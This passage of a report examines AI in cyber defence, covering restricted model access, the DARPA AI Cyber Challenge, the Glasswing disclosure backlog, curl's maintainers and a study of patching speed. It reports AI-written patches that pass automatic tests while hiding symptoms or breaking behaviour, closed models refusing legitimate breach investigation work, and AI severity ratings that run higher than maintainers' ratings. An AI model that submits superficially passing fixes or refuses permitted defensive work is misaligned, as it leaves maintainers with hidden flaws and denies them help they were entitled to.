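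Defenders who get the strongest model first may need it to find an old flaw, but once they publish the fix, an attacker with a weaker model may be able to exploit the flaw on systems that haven't been updated. Attackers can therefore gain the ability to exploit such flaws before they can find them on their own. Giving defenders the model first helps most where updates reach users quickly and automatically.

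### The case for giving defenders access first

Restricting a model's release gives defenders time to remove flaws. Early access for a few organisations can protect many others, because a fix to a widely used browser or operating system reaches people who never had the model. Anthropic's August arrangement gives more defenders the model's results without giving them control of it.

CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June 2026, found it still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore went too far when it argued that month that freely available models had already closed the gap. A delay of a few months also helps protect software that updates itself, though it does almost nothing for equipment that owners replace every 20 years. Uren's argument is stronger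 as a reason not to rely on restriction for long.

Restricting access also excludes defenders. A small hospital or a volunteer maintainer is less likely to get early access than a large technology company, although both may face the same attackers later. Safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the leading US models refused to help, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The closed models' safeguards did not treat the work as defensive. Vetted access reduces this problem only for organisations that have applied before an emergency.

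### Why attacks may lag behind capability

The new capability did not immediately lead to a visible wave of attacks. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but there was no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws found.

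Three weeks later the agency said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Both statements can be true. Attackers may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks more than the total. The later statement may also reflect incidents that took weeks to investigate.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. Chismon quotes a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that begins "All offensive problems are technical problems". If so, a better model should help attackers almost at once, though breaking in is only part of what most attackers do.

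A criminal gang that locks companies' files and demands payment might break into 20 companies a month and have only enough staff to negotiate with that many. If an AI model helped it break into 200 a month, its income would not grow tenfold unless it could also negotiate with more victims and launder more payments. AI may speed up some of this work, but the gang would still need victims that are able and willing to pay.

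Computing costs are a weaker limit. Attacking a network like Zero Energy would cost $168, which is trivial compared with a large ransom. Low costs also make smaller victims worth attacking. However, criminals also pay for failed attempts, and real networks with active defenders may cause many more failures than AISI's range did.

Many attackers also have little need for new flaws, because old weaknesses still work. When AI models reached real systems during security tests over the summer, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. An attacker who already has more easy targets than they have time to attack gains little from a model that finds difficult ones. Such a model would become more useful to them if defenders fixed the easy weaknesses.

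Spies have different limits from criminals. An intelligence agency that wants the emails of three ministries has no reason to attack 300 hospitals. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. A state may also avoid destructive attacks for fear of sanctions or a counterattack, and save its access to a rival's networks for a future conflict. A lack of visible damage is therefore weak evidence that a state lacks the capability.

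Criminals can also fear retaliation. In May 2021 the DarkSide gang's attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast. Within days the gang announced that it was shutting down, and in June US authorities recovered most of the bitcoin ransom. A better model does not remove the risk of retaliation, and may increase it by making it easier to carry out a disruptive attack by mistake.

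If attackers have enough staff for only 30 attacks a month, they will carry out 30 whether the backlog holds 100 open flaws or 1,000. The number will rise when they recruit more people or automate the work that was holding them back. In Yun and colleagues' model, by contrast, ten times as many open flaws would mean ten times as many successful attacks.

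## Automated finding and patching in the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

Defenders can clear a backlog of software flaws sooner if AI can both find and fix them. The largest public test of this was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. The systems wrote patches quickly and cheaply, but many AI-written patches are wrong even though they pass every automatic check.

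### Rules and prizes

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won the new contest, the earlier contest used simplified programs on an artificial type of computer. The new contest used software that companies and hospitals rely on, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark.

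Seven of the 42 teams got through the semifinal in August 2024 and had a year to improve their systems. In the final, each system ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges, with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. Some challenges covered a whole program, while others covered only a recent change to one. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, most of them new variants of old, publicly known ones, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, explained that the rules prohibited human interaction.

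A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch, with fewer points for late answers. *SoK*, an analysis of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), describes a mild penalty for wrong answers. A team that was right half the time on a challenge lost 6% of its points for that challenge.

According to DARPA (2024), the prizes totaled $29.5 million over the whole contest, and teams had to agree to release their systems as open source to accept a prize. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits won $3 million, and Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals, won $1.5 million.

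### How a system gets from source code to a patch

All seven systems used fuzzers. A fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, changes them at random and runs the program on each result. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new parts to change further. Fuzzers need a harness, a small program that passes each input to the code under test. They also rely on sanitizers, checks that stop the program with an error report when it does something forbidden, such as writing outside its own memory.

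Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, combined fuzzers with language models in these steps:

1. An ordinary parsing tool indexes the source code, so that the language models can look up functions.
2. A language model reads the code and writes short Python scripts that generate inputs. Some of these are seeds for the fuzzers, and others are direct attempts to trigger a flaw.
3. Many fuzzers run in parallel, changing the inputs and sharing the useful ones.
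4. When a sanitizer reports a crash, Buttercup saves the input as proof of the flaw. An older tool, ClusterFuzz, groups crashes that appear to have the same cause.
5. Language models work out the cause, choose a way to fix it and write the patch.
6. Conventional software rebuilds the program, replays up to 15 crashing inputs and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, another language model studies the failure and the system tries again.

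Language models helped most where random changes to an input rarely produce a valid one. If a program accepts only compressed files, for example, a random change usually produces a file it cannot decompress, so the fuzzer rarely reaches the code that runs after decompression. A language model can read the code and write a script that compresses the input correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested fuzzing alone on the planted flaws under laboratory conditions. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules. In the contest, the teams found 22 flaws that these fuzzers missed. Fifteen of those were in challenges that pointed to a recent change, which gave the systems a rough location to search.

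The winning system, Atlantis, used a wider range of methods, including eight patching agents. It calculated which inputs would make a program take a particular path, instead of waiting for a fuzzer to find one by chance. Its developers, Team Atlanta, concluded that traditional program analysis remained essential and had needed extensive engineering to work on large programs.

### What the teams found and fixed

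| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |

The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gave lower figures for the final, crediting "one AI system" with finding 77% of the flaws and patching 61%. Those percentages match DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, which counted 70 planted flaws. The contest's administrator later corrected that number to 63, according to an editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 54 flaws found and 43 patched are also combined totals for all seven teams, not the results of one system.

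DARPA's article also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams found, but teams patched 43 of the 54 flaws they found, which is 80%. In the semifinal, they patched 15 of 22, or 68%. Most of the improvement over the year therefore came from finding more flaws. The rules on patching had also become less restrictive, because semifinalists could score only for patching flaws they had proved themselves.

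Results for single systems can be worked out from the submission totals and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues give:

| Team | Flaws found | Correct patches | Share of its patches that were correct | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | 84% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | 79% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | 32% | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | 23% | $75,400 |
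| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | 75% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | 33% | $7,800 |

The best single system found 68% of the planted flaws and patched 49%. NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* gives the same totals for Buttercup as the table.

Technical failures explain much of the gap between teams' scores. Trail of Bits and Theori scored little after the middle of the final, probably because Wireshark's test files needed about a terabyte of disk space and crashed their systems. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's software prevented it from submitting most of its patches, so the low scores understate what some of the systems could do. However, the flaws were not especially hard, and a basic patching agent could correctly fix about half of them in the laboratory. Every scored challenge also came with a working harness, which many real projects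 lack.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these flaws and 11 patches in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. The semifinalists had found only one, in the database software SQLite3.

Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. That shortens only the time it takes to write a fix, and system owners would still need as long as before to install it.

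DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152, where a task could be a crashing input, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a set of linked findings. At that price, the $359,000 the teams spent in total would pay for about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues' totals imply only about 430 correct submissions without duplicates, or roughly $800 each. DARPA's average probably includes duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 crashing inputs for the same flaw. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 per correct patch and Trail of Bits about $2,100, including the cost of finding the flaws. These costs are still low compared with an engineer's salary, but they exclude the two years of work spent building the systems.

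### What a passing patch proves

Automatic repair systems usually test a patch in three ways. The system in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), for instance, compiles the patched program, replays the input that crashed it and runs the project's existing tests. It stops at the first patch that passes all three. Such a patch prevents the original input from crashing the program, but it may leave the underlying mistake in place or break something that no test covers.

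A flaw in the programming language PHP shows the difference. PHP's range() function makes a list of the values between two endpoints. PHP gives each type of value a number: 5 for a decimal, 6 for a string of text and 7 for an array. To decide whether both endpoints were strings, range() added their type numbers and checked whether the sum was at least 12, the total for two strings. A decimal and an array also add up to 12, so a call such as range(9.9, []) made PHP treat the array as text and crash.

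PHP's developers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. Another possible patch makes PHP report an error at the point of the crash if either endpoint is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But the second also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text to a number. The update would therefore break programs that use such calls.

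Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used this example to argue for a stricter check. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects, along with the tests that developers added when they fixed each bug. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90% of cases, but only 61% of its patches passed the developers' tests. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, scored 78% and 44%. A patch can fail these tests and still remove the vulnerability. The stricter PHP patch does so, for example, but a maintainer would have good reason to reject it.

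Zhang and colleagues had experts check patches that two basic agents wrote for the contest's flaws. The patches had passed every automatic test, but 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits did better in the contest itself, where 16% and 21% of their submitted patches were wrong. The more accurate systems tested patches against several crashing inputs, had a language model criticize the patches, or ran a fuzzer on the patched program. Shellphish ran its fuzzer for five minutes after each patch and submitted no wrong patches, though it submitted only 11.

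Newer models have narrowed the gap. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of models and coding tools from February 2026 on the same 63 flaws. The best combination correctly fixed about 45, compared with 33 for a 2025 version of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. About 20% of the patches that passed the automatic tests were still wrong, down from 38%.

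The reviewers found 145 wrong patches across the ten combinations. Most often, the patch changed the program's normal behavior, as in the PHP example. Other patches hid the symptom, for example by enlarging a block of memory instead of correcting the calculation that overflowed it. Some still relied on data the attacker controls, as when several models tried to fix a flaw in Wireshark by checking the length stated in a network packet, which the sender can set to any number.

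Running several agents and having a model choose the best patch generally matched or beat the best single agent, and three agents were usually enough. The chosen patch could still be wrong, so a person has to check it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code's patches for all 63 flaws cost about $120 in model use, but checking them took a person-week of expert time.

If 20 of every 100 passing patches are wrong and nobody knows which, a maintainer has to review all 100. Skipping the review would make the backlog look shorter, but some flaws would remain, and the published patches could lead attackers to them.

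### After the contest

Four teams released their systems on the day DARPA announced the winners, and the other three agreed to release theirs later. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that got their technology into software used in critical infrastructure. Adoption was difficult because the systems were built for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a volunteer maintainer may have one computer and no budget. Georgia Tech researchers started OSS-CRS, a project to make the technology easier to reuse, and Team Atlanta has added new versions of its patching agents to it.

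By November 2026, general-purpose models could do much of the work that had needed a specially built system in 2025. That month, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automatic pipeline that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and generated patches for them in a single run. Each flaw would let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take fuller control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, including finding the flaw and testing whether it was exploitable. That is well below Team Atlanta's $3,300 per correct patch, but OpenAI's figure counts generated patches, some of which may be wrong.

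AI models have made more mistakes when patching harder flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex, serious flaws from the public catalogue. They varied the instructions, the tools and the accuracy of the information they gave the models. Few of the patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without changing how the software behaved. The researchers concluded that highly automated patching is currently more likely to do harm than to fix the flaw. Six deliberately difficult cases are too few to support that conclusion for software in general, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. The results are better evidence that the most serious flaws still need an engineer who knows the code.

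Trail of Bits has kept engineers involved in its own work since the contest. In June 2026 it joined OpenAI in a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source projects. According to OpenAI, one of the programme's tools searches for variants of old flaws, uses AI agents to filter the results and sends the strongest to security engineers, who confirm them by hand. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, almost immediately fixed the flaws the company reported to them.

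## From reported flaw to published fix

After an AI model reports a flaw, people usually still have to decide whether it is real, whether somebody has already reported it, how serious it is and how to fix it without breaking anything else. Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, provides the best public record of how long this takes. Large software companies have fixed hundreds of the flaws the model found. In open-source projects, reports have arrived much faster than fixes.

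### From candidate to report

Anthropic (2026) runs a public dashboard that counts the flaws its models have found in open-source software at each step. The count starts with candidates, which are crashes and suspected flaws that nobody has checked yet. Coopersmith (2026) recorded several of the dashboard's original figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, so readers can compare them with the November figures.

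| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, Anthropic sent about 3,500 reports and the number of known patches grew by about 530, or one patch for every six to seven reports. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled.

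Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each candidate flaw, reassess its severity and write a report for the maintainer. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 findings by this route. Some of the others had already been reported, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still waiting to be reported to maintainers because it and the firms lack the capacity.

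The 94% is also based on a looser standard than a maintainer would use. It includes real bugs that a project is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker normally can't reach the code, and bugs that turn out to be duplicates.

Duplicate reports are common when many people search the same code with similar tools. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) says that the security company Aisle had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic also reported some flaws twice. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that several totals fell in November because many reported findings had proved to be duplicates of its other findings. Each of these duplicates presumably took up some of a maintainer's time.

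### Judging severity

People use severity ratings to decide which flaws to fix first, so a maintainer with 50 reports and time for ten needs ratings they can trust. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

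The way Anthropic chooses what to report probably widens this gap. Claude had rated only 27% of the 23,019 candidates in May as high or critical. Anthropic sends those to reviewers first, so the findings that reach maintainers include a disproportionate number that Claude overrated. The outside reviewers also disagreed with Claude, though less strongly. By May, they had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for about 62%.

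A maintainer often has information that the model lacks, such as whether anyone uses the affected feature or whether an attacker would need to control the machine already. Garrity suspects that Claude's ratings were generic because nobody gave it expert instructions. This is hard to check because Anthropic does not publish the individual scores behind each rating.

### Why the counts of fixes differ

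In September, Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 candidates on Anthropic's dashboard but only 2,736 entries in its ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The ledger marked 202 of these as fixed, while the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws.

Anthropic's secrecy rules probably explain much of the difference. For an undisclosed flaw, the ledger shows only a hash, a digital fingerprint computed from the details. Outsiders cannot work out the flaw from the hash, but they can later use it to check that Anthropic has not changed its account. Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. Under its policy at the time, it generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the update. A flaw patched in August could therefore count as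 patched on the dashboard at once but still be listed in the ledger as reported in September. The two also differed in May, when the dashboard showed 97 patches and the ledger showed 27.

This is an inference from the rules, and it does not explain everything. Garrity found 82 CVE numbers in the main ledger but 70 in Anthropic's separate list of CVEs. He suspected that AI had helped to produce the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough. Anthropic had updated it only twice by then, both times in bulk.

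Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of reviewed findings were real, because the 245 entries marked as withdrawn outnumbered the fixed ones. However, Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to its details produces a new hash and a new entry, so the number of withdrawals is a poor measure of false alarms.

### How long maintainers have

Security researchers usually give a maintainer a fixed period to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic allowed 90 days, and could add 14 more if the maintainer was making progress. Most of these periods had not expired when it published its first results in May. Anthropic gave two reasons for the low number of patches: this timing, and the fact that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

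By November the deadlines explained much less, because every report sent by 22 May was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 known patches had been for those 1,596 reports, about 970 reports would still have had no known fix. Some of these were probably duplicates, had been fixed without an announcement, or described bugs that the maintainer saw no need to repair. But these cases are unlikely to account for all 970, especially since many of the 629 patches must have been for later reports.

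In May, Anthropic said that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched, and so leaves out the slowest cases. In open-source projects, maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic had reported at those severities.

For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the disclosure deadline to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target is seven days. Shorter deadlines give attackers less time to find a flaw before the software's users learn about it. But if maintainers don't fix flaws faster, Anthropic will either publish more flaws that have no patch or grant more extensions. It promises to agree a sustainable pace with a project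 before sending it many findings, which would protect the maintainers but leave more flaws waiting to be reported.

That queue is already long. Garrity calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all the candidates at its initial pace. Since May, Anthropic has added about 15,000 candidates and 3,500 reports. Many candidates will be rejected when people check them, so the true backlog of flaws is smaller than these figures, but nobody can say by how much until the checks are done.

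### Firefox and curl

Mozilla could handle far more reports than most projects. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that Mozilla found while testing Mythos Preview. According to Pesoli, 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Mozilla had connected the model to its existing fuzzing system, which generated test cases, ran them on many temporary machines and removed results that matched known bugs. The findings then went through Mozilla's normal process for triage, checking patches and releasing updates.

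In an earlier collaboration, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search nearly 6,000 Firefox files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 proved to be vulnerabilities. If, as Pesoli assumes, an expert needs between half an hour and two hours to check a report, checking all 112 would take 56 to 224 hours, or about 2.5 to 10 hours for each vulnerability, before anyone started on a fix. A browser maker with a security team can manage that workload.

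The file-transfer tool curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, on phones, cars, televisions and servers, but no company owns it. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and works on it full time, described curl's first Mythos scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, a post from May 2026. Mythos analysed 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team concluded that three of the reports described documented behaviour, one described an ordinary bug, and one described a real vulnerability of low severity.

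Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. But other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. The scan also missed many flaws. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18, then the most in any curl update, after a community effort prompted by the Mythos finding. A scan with few results is therefore weak evidence that code is safe.

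By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, says that for each one he checks the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, works out when the bug entered the code, drafts an advisory and discusses all this with the finder and the rest of the team. Work on a report ends early if the claim turns out to be wrong, but most reports are wrong in at least one respect. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven new reports and one confirmed vulnerability in one week in April. Many of the other reports described plain bugs or unclear documentation.

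These maintainers accepted between a seventh and a fifth of the reports as vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94% of candidates. The figures do not measure the same thing, because the samples come from different models and different kinds of checking. Still, confirming that a bug is real evidently establishes much less than confirming that it is a security problem that needs fixing, and the maintainer usually has to make that distinction.

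### Closing the door to reports

Under this pressure, curl cut back its reporting programme twice in 2026. The first cut was a response to the large numbers of worthless reports that people had used AI to send during 2025 in the hope of a reward. On 1 February the project ended its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports. It tried taking reports through GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, but found this inadequate and returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), worthless reports were no longer a problem from then on.

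Good reports proved to be more work than bad ones, because a maintainer can reject an obviously false claim in minutes but has to investigate a detailed and plausible one. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August.

The maintainers feared a flood of reports when they reopened after the pause. The first arrived after half an hour, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted only seven in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while".

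The break gave tired people a rest and seems to have done no visible harm, but nobody knows how many finders gave up, published elsewhere or kept what they had found. The timing was also lucky, because a serious report arrived in the autumn. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) describes it as a "rather significant flaw", and the project brought its October release forward by a few weeks to fix it. If the finder had tried to report the flaw on 1 July, the maintainers would not have read about it for a month.

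Companies that fix their own code avoid some of these delays. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning tool Claude Security, business customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they did not have to coordinate with volunteers. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, launched Akrites in June, a shared security response team for important open-source projects. A shared team can take over coordination and some of the checking, but somebody who knows the code still has to approve each change.

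### Did more discoveries slow the vendors down?

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), an econometric study from November 2026, tested whether companies with Mythos Preview were fixing flaws more slowly. Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, and 720 entries found only in China's national database. The study compared 13 Glasswing members (the 12 launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models.

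The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. If both groups would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate, any additional growth among the Glasswing firms is the effect of access. For each firm i and month t from October 2025 to September 2026, Mosk estimated

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access,

where N is the number of vulnerabilities published in the firm's products, and access is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences between companies, and the month effect absorbs whatever affected all of them at the same time. The estimate of β was 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120%, or roughly 36 more per firm each month than the earlier average of 29.

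High-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their previous level. The firms' own staff were credited with 32 finds per firm each month, up from four. Mosk also checked whether the firms were just publishing flaws they had long known about. This is unlikely, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22.

Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison. They are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. Most publish few vulnerabilities, and five firms account for about two-thirds of the Chinese total. But a test using a false launch date a year earlier showed no effect, and the two groups' trends did not differ significantly before the actual launch.

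Measured against 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%. That comparison had to end in May because some of those firms may have received the model in June. In the main comparison, the effect was much smaller in the first two months than later. I therefore think the shorter period explains most of the difference between the two estimates, and that access increased disclosures substantially, though the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

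To measure fixing speed, Mosk used 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from independent researchers, had reported to vendors between October 2025 and June 2026. Its records show when it told the vendor and when it published the flaw after a fix. On the study's logarithmic scale, the time that Glasswing firms took changed by −0.329 relative to other vendors, with a standard error of 0.232. The central estimate is therefore that they became about 28% faster. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval,

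−0.329 + 1.96 × 0.232 ≈ 0.126,

and e^0.126 is about 1.13. This is how the study rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

The share of flaws fixed within 90 days, a much less precise measure from the same records, rose by 13 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 55. Linux distributions, which package other people's software for users, also showed no clear slowdown. They typically shipped a fix for a Glasswing firm's flaw within a day of publication, both before and after the launch.

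### What the disclosed flaws leave out

Mosk's measures cover only flaws that vendors fixed and disclosed. Suppose a company fixes 50 flaws a month, taking 30 days for each, and then a model finds 500 more. If the company keeps fixing 50 a month at the same speed and leaves the rest on a private list, public records will show no delay.

The Zero Day Initiative's records have a similar gap. Before the launch, a typical flaw took about 110 days from report to fix. A flaw reported in June and still unfixed when the data ended in October would be missing, even though it would be evidence of a slowdown. The same cut-off applies to the comparison firms, which reduces the problem but does not remove it if only the Glasswing firms slowed down.

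There is some evidence of such a hidden backlog. Anthropic reported in May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in a month. Mosk estimates 36 additional disclosures a month per firm, or about 470 across the 13 firms. At that rate, they would need about 21 months to disclose 10,000. The comparison is uneven because the 10,000 flaws belong to many more organisations and the ratings may be too high. Even so, the gap is large enough that the capacity to fix flaws could be the limiting factor without showing up in the study's results.

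The study does show that a large increase in published fixes did not noticeably delay these companies' other fixes. They are some of the richest software makers in the world, so the result is weak evidence about curl. The study also found no evidence that attackers had exploited the additional flaws.

Some flaw reporting may have shifted to other projects. Independent researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese software. The decline may partly continue an earlier trend. But if people without Mythos Preview now search software that the large companies are not searching, smaller vendors will receive more reports.

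### From unknown flaws to known but unfixed ones

Until recently, most unfixed flaws were ones that nobody had found. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) argues that when flaws are cheap to find, most unfixed ones are flaws that a company has found, confirmed and decided to leave in its product for now. He measures this with remediation coverage, the share of identified flaws that have been fixed when a product ships. The identified flaws left unfixed are the residue. If a company identifies 100 flaws and fixes 60 before release, its coverage is 60% and its residue is 40 flaws.

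The flaws left unfixed may be disproportionately dangerous, because people tend to fix the easy ones first. Suppose 80 of the 100 flaws take a day each to fix, and the other 20 take ten days each because they involve the design of the whole system. A team that has 80 days and wants the highest coverage will fix all the easy flaws and report that 80% are fixed. But if each design flaw is five times as useful to an attacker as an easy one, the remaining 20 account for more than half of the total danger from the 100 flaws. Sistany admits that the pattern has exceptions. For example, a memory error in code that reads files from strangers can be both quick to fix and very useful to an attacker.

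The list of unfixed flaws also becomes a target. An attacker who steals a company's bug tracker gets flaws that somebody has already found, confirmed and ranked, without having to search the source code for them. Many companies keep these records in the same system as ordinary bugs, with the same access controls, so finding a flaw without fixing it can increase the risk.

However, a flaw is just as exploitable when the software's maker doesn't know about it, and a company that does know can switch off the affected feature, watch for attacks or prepare a patch in advance. Whether looking for flaws does more good than harm depends mainly on whether attackers would have found them anyway. That becomes more likely as strong models spread, which strengthens the case for looking. In the months before attackers have such models, stealing a badly protected list of unfixed flaws may be easier for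 them than finding flaws themselves.

AI can also write patches, but Sistany says that writing the code was rarely the slow part. Teams have to check what else a change affects, adapt it to older versions that customers still use, and schedule a release. He has no published breakdown of this work, and presents his view as a claim for others to test. The claim fits curl, where writing the patch is one task among many, better than it fits the companies that patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

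The law gives companies little reason to reveal known flaws they haven't fixed. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Companies don't have to report a flaw they found themselves until somebody exploits it, and the Act's requirements on fixing flaws don't apply until December 2027.

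A duty to report every known flaw could backfire, since the easiest way to comply would be to stop looking. Sistany traces this objection to the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who in 2004 questioned the value of finding security holes. Coverage has the same weakness as a measure, because a company can raise its percentage by scanning less of its code. Sistany therefore wants buyers to ask for each release's coverage, along with a description of what the company scanned and how. No vendor publishes such a figure yet.

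## How long organizations take to install fixes

Web browsers usually install published fixes automatically within days, but a large organisation can take weeks or months to patch its servers. It spends much of that time checking that the update won't break anything.

### A patch inside a large organisation

Imagine a bank with 20,000 computers. A software maker publishes a patch for a serious flaw in a component that many websites use. The bank first has to find out which of its machines contain the component. This can be difficult, because components come bundled inside other products and departments sometimes set up servers without telling anyone. Scanning software can keep an inventory up to date automatically, but only for machines it can reach.

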